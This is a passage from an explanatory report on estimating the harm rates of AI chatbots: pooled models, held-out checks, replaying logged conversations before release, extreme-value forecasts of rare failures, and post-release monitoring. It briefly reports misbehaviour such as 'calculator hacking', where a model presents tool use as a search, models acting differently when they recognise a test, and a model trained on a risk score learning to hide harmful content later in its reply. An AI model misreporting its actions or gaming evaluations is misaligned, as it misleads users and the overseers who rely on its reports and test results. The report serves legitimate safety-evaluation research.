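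That is encouraging for additive models, but the method could have missed smaller interactions. In simulated data, it found 84% of interactions as large as one standard deviation of the unexplained variation in ratings. At 0.4 standard deviations, it found between 38% and 53%, depending on the direction of the effect. The study also measured what models assume about people, not whether their answers are safe, and it did not look for three-way interactions.

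Audits that use a weaker standard can find interactions that aren't there. Many report an interaction whenever a combination fares worse than either trait alone, which also happens when two effects simply add up. In simulated data with no interactions, this rule flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset.

### Outliers

Even if most effects are additive, developers usually worry about the exceptions. Suppose vulnerability, setting and purpose have two levels each, and tests have found a harm rate of 1% in seven of the eight scenarios. A pairwise model then predicts 1% for the eighth. If that scenario is a highly vulnerable user asking a consumer chatbot for help with a personal decision, the system could fail every time and the model would still predict 1%. More tests of the other seven would narrow the uncertainty range around this prediction without correcting it.

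Pooling can hide an outlier even after testing has found it. With the prior used earlier, five unsafe responses in five tests give an estimate of

(5 + 1) / (5 + 100) = 5.7%.

The developer has seen only failures, yet the estimate is below 6%. Herlihy and colleagues found a milder form of this in speech recognition. Black men had the highest raw error rates and white women the lowest, and pooling moved the estimates for both groups towards the middle. If the raw rates for Black men were accurate, the pooled estimates understated them.

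A better prior can largely fix this for tested scenarios. Suppose that, under this prior, one scenario in 1,000 is unusual and its harm rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Five failures in five tests then raise the estimate to about 86%, because they would be almost impossible in an ordinary scenario. Five safe responses still give an estimate of 0.95%. The developer should also publish the raw counts and run more tests wherever those counts differ sharply from the model's estimates.

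Changing the prior raises the estimate for an untested scenario only slightly, from 1% to about 1.05%. The new estimate is a reasonable average over similar scenarios, but it doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

### Checking predictions on held-out scenarios

The usual reply to the outlier objection is that a developer can test the model by fitting it to some scenarios and comparing its predictions for the rest with their actual results. If the model ignores an important interaction, some predictions should be clearly wrong. As a related safeguard for their own tool, Arif and colleagues suggest spending a small part of the budget on combinations of three changes when interactions seem likely.

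A held-out check can reveal an interaction only if the held-out set includes a scenario where it occurs. With eight dimensions of five levels each, a failure that depends on three particular levels occurs in 0.8% of scenarios, so the developer needs about 370 randomly chosen scenarios for a 95% chance of including at least one where it occurs. A failure that depends on four levels requires about 1,900 scenarios, and one that depends on five requires about 9,300. Random testing would need just as many, so a held-out check is no better at finding complex interactions. These figures assume that the system always fails when the levels occur together. If it fails only sometimes, each held-out scenario needs several tests.

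Small samples make individual comparisons weak. Five safe responses are consistent with a predicted unsafe response rate of 1%, but a system with a rate of 20% would also produce them about a third of the time. A developer can get a clearer result by combining scenarios with similar predictions, such as 100 scenarios each predicted at 1%, and checking whether about 1% of all the responses are unsafe. But the predictions would also pass this check if 99 of those scenarios were perfectly safe and one always failed.

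Sampling error can also make a good estimation method look bad. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing* compared seven ways of estimating users' satisfaction with 21 language models in three types of conversation. Checking the chosen method against held-out results overstated its error several times over, because those results were themselves noisy. Correcting for that noise gave a figure close to the true error. However, both figures weighted each group's error by its traffic, so a bad estimate for a rare group would hardly have affected them.

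The choice of scenarios to hold out also matters, because a developer that holds out only scenarios with plenty of tests will learn nothing about the rare ones. The main analysis by Rahul and colleagues had a similar gap. It tested only pairs of traits with at least 50 fictional people, which excluded 47 combinations of caste and socioeconomic status, and it had too little data to detect an interaction between caste and class. They found that interaction in 12 of the 13 models when they ran a separate experiment that changed only the identity labels in otherwise identical descriptions.

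The developer should draw some held-out scenarios at random from the whole table, including ones that rarely occur in use. It should also hold out whole combinations, such as every scenario in which a highly vulnerable user asks about debt. Otherwise the data used to fit the model will include that pair in other settings, and the check will not measure how well the model predicts pairs that are missing from its data.

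Choosing different scenarios won't reveal an error that the judge makes in all of them. If the judge ignores the user's vulnerability, its scores will lack the differences that would have been hard to predict, so an additive model will predict the held-out scores very well. People therefore have to label some of the held-out responses too.

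## Sampling real use and forecasting rare failures

A developer whose chatbot already has users can draw conversations at random from its logs instead of inventing scenarios. Each scenario then comes up about as often as in real use, in users' own words, so the share of unsafe responses is a direct estimate of the average harm rate. If 0.1% of conversations are with highly vulnerable users asking about debt, a sample of 200,000 will contain about 200 of them, even if nobody thought to put such users in the specification.

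The developer still learns little about most individual scenarios. If 1.3 million conversations were spread evenly over 390,625 scenarios, each scenario would have about three, and real use is far from even. As with stratified sampling, the developer can make a claim about the average but not about every scenario.

### The gap between benchmarks and real use

Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within each benchmark scored 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as dissimilar to each other as to the real queries. The gap with real use is unsurprising, because any collection of prompts on one subject would differ from general traffic, but it limits what a developer can conclude when a model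 shows no failures on these benchmarks.

Suppose a system is unsafe only when people ask about debt. If debt questions made up one in a million test prompts but most of real use, the system would almost certainly pass the test and then be unsafe most of the time in practice. Kaur uses this kind of example to show that a null result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate under another. The developer also needs a *linking assumption* about how the two distributions are related.

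A developer could assume that no prompt is more than *c* times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in real use is then at most *c* times the rate in the test. After 3,000 safe responses, a developer who could justify *c* = 20 could claim a harm rate below 2% in real use, compared with below 0.1% on the test prompts. The assumption fails for every value of *c* if users send a kind of prompt that the test leaves out.

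Conversely, safe responses to ordinary users give no upper bound on the harm rate for deliberate attackers, who are rare in the logs and can change their methods when a new model comes out. Kaur points out that AdvBench and HarmBench could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

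### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before release, a new model has no logs of its own. OpenAI therefore replays conversations that people had with an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, along with everything that came before them.
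2. Delete the older model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Have a model judge look for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
4. After release, judge the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for earlier models retrospectively. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15.

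Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the real rate of misbehavior would rise or fall between models in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of them.

However, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well for GPT-5.4. This simpler forecast was better in 9 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test found no overall advantage for replaying. Replaying did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs to know about those categories but can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

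The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, most of the error remained, so it came mainly from a difference between the replay software and the real product, and much less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

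Replayed conversations also look real to the model. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, then had a judge try to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. Guessing would lead the judge to choose the simulated session 50% of the time. It did so 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, and 11.6% of the time without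 them.

### What the logs leave out

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments, among others. The rates therefore describe the remaining users, who may differ from those left out in ways that matter for safety. For example, someone might choose a temporary chat to ask about suicide, or attach a bank statement when asking about debt.

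Logs also contain only what users typed. If James asks what to do with an inheritance without mentioning his credit cards, a judge reading the conversation will score the answer as it would for anyone else. Removing personal details protects his privacy but can remove facts that show he is vulnerable. A developer could ask a sample of consenting users about their circumstances and purposes, though people with harmful purposes would have little reason to answer honestly. The developer could also let the judge read the rest of the original conversation, where users sometimes reveal why they asked.

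Outside evaluators usually have no access to private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. An outsider could use forecasts from WildChat to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to check a strict limit on failure rates.

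Even the developer's own logs are too small to reveal the rarest failures reliably. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

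A single response shows only whether the system failed that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to it will show a particular behaviour. If that behaviour is an unsafe response, a scenario's harm rate is the average elicitation probability of its prompts. A query with a 1% probability will usually look safe in a single test, but it is much more dangerous than one with a probability of one in a billion.

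A few queries can account for almost all the risk. Suppose one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and every other query has a probability of one in a billion. A million queries would include about ten of the dangerous ones, which would produce about five harmful responses. The rest together would produce about 0.001. Risk can also build up without any dangerous query. A million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, would produce about ten harmful responses.

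Jones and colleagues forecast *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. This is roughly the highest probability to expect among *n* queries. A developer with 1,000 test queries can estimate *Q*(100) directly, but has to extrapolate to *Q*(100,000). The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
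3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the share *S* of queries that score higher, and fit the straight line log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
4. To forecast for *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*. Converting this back gives *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

If the highest probability is written as a power of ten, the straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, that fraction is a third.

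| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 (one in a million) | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 (one in 10,000) | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 (0.2%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 (1.7%) | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19 (6.5%) | Forecast |

No test query came close to failing regularly, but the forecast for a million queries includes one that would fail about once in 15 attempts.

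The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume this type, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range a developer can test.

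### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for much larger sets. They tested Claude models from 2024 and usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of just the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

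| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better than the log-normal method, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

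A smaller experiment was closer to what developers want to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The sampling limited how large the errors could be, because a few hundred responses can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. When no test query had a probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

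In these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate a thousand times further. Jones and colleagues think this is reasonable because the added distance is small on a logarithmic scale, but they didn't test it. They also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which rules out attackers who adapt to the model.

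### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found much worse results on real prompts. They measured the probability that a response to a WildChat prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

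They trace such errors to three causes. The first is chance, because the line depends on a few queries. With the usual fitting method, this tends to make forecasts too high. The second is that the true relationship may curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is that the test may lack a rare kind of query that appears later, which makes the forecast too low. This can happen in the earlier example, in which one query in 100,000 fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, and no one could infer from the harmless queries that dangerous ones exist.

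Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its forecasts become more accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that training a model on a risk score can make the score less meaningful, for example if the model learns to put the harmful part later in its reply.

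The forecast also depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples because they sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They then weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. A response that was 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version counted as 1/1,000 of a failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models.

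Their results show why testing one response per query is misleading. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests in its single most likely response, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary rewording could also change the probability of an answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording per request could miss most of the danger. For one request, Phi-4's probability of answering was about 5 in a trillion, but for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000.

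Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this was an easy test because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. They also split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably appeared in both sets in different words.

Another approach splits a rare failure into a series of more common steps. A tester could find the worst 10% of prompts, explore similar ones to find the worst 10% of those, and so on. Six such steps reach the worst one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. But they built their prompts from random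 numbers, and they warn that their results don't show how often real users would see these failures. Estimating that would again require a linking assumption.

### When use changes after testing

A new group of users can change the average harm rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose the rate is 0.1% for existing users and a new group grows to 5% of use. The average stays at 0.1% if the new group has the same rate, but rises to about 1.1% if its rate is 20%. More tests of existing users would not reveal the new group's rate.

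A new feature can have the same effect without any new users. Guo and colleagues found that models answered more of the same harmful requests when given memories of a user's ordinary life. A developer who replayed old conversations without those memories would miss the increase. When people use a model for a new purpose, the developer may have no old conversations to replay. WildChat, for instance, has few conversations like those people now have with AI agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest.

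Changes in use did little to reduce the accuracy of the GPT-5 forecasts, but those models were released only months apart. Williams and colleagues say their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next.

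Checking whether new conversations resemble old ones overall can help a developer detect dangerous changes that cause common failures, but not those that cause only the rarest. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. For example, if one new user in a million sends a prompt that always fails, the overall statistics will barely change.

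### Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can measure the new model's behaviour with its actual users and features. This is how OpenAI learned that calculator hacking was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the company had forecast. But judges that look only for known problems will miss new ones.

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) looked for new problems by using models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to work out whether the chatbot had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the chatbot's code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained.

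Users don't always react to harm, though. James might lose $560 over a year without connecting it to the chatbot's advice, and someone who gets help with a crime will probably be pleased. Sheahan describes a chatbot that helped a user write increasingly intense pleas for a gift card, a common form of scam. The system flagged the conversation only because the pleas sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". As with STELLAR's search, the share of violations among flagged conversations doesn't measure the overall rate of harm.

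Monitoring provides far more data than testing, but rare failures are still hard to find among false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe conversations, people looking for a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have to read roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use, which could warn developers before a failure happens. In the table's example, the forecast for 10,000 queries was 0.2%. If the highest probability among the first 10,000 real queries was 5%, the developer would know that the forecast for a million was probably too low and could fix the model or restrict its use.

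A developer can also limit the damage by releasing a new feature to a few users first. If the feature fails once in 1,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations would produce about ten failures, while a million conversations would produce about 1,000. The trial would be less informative if its volunteers differed from later users.
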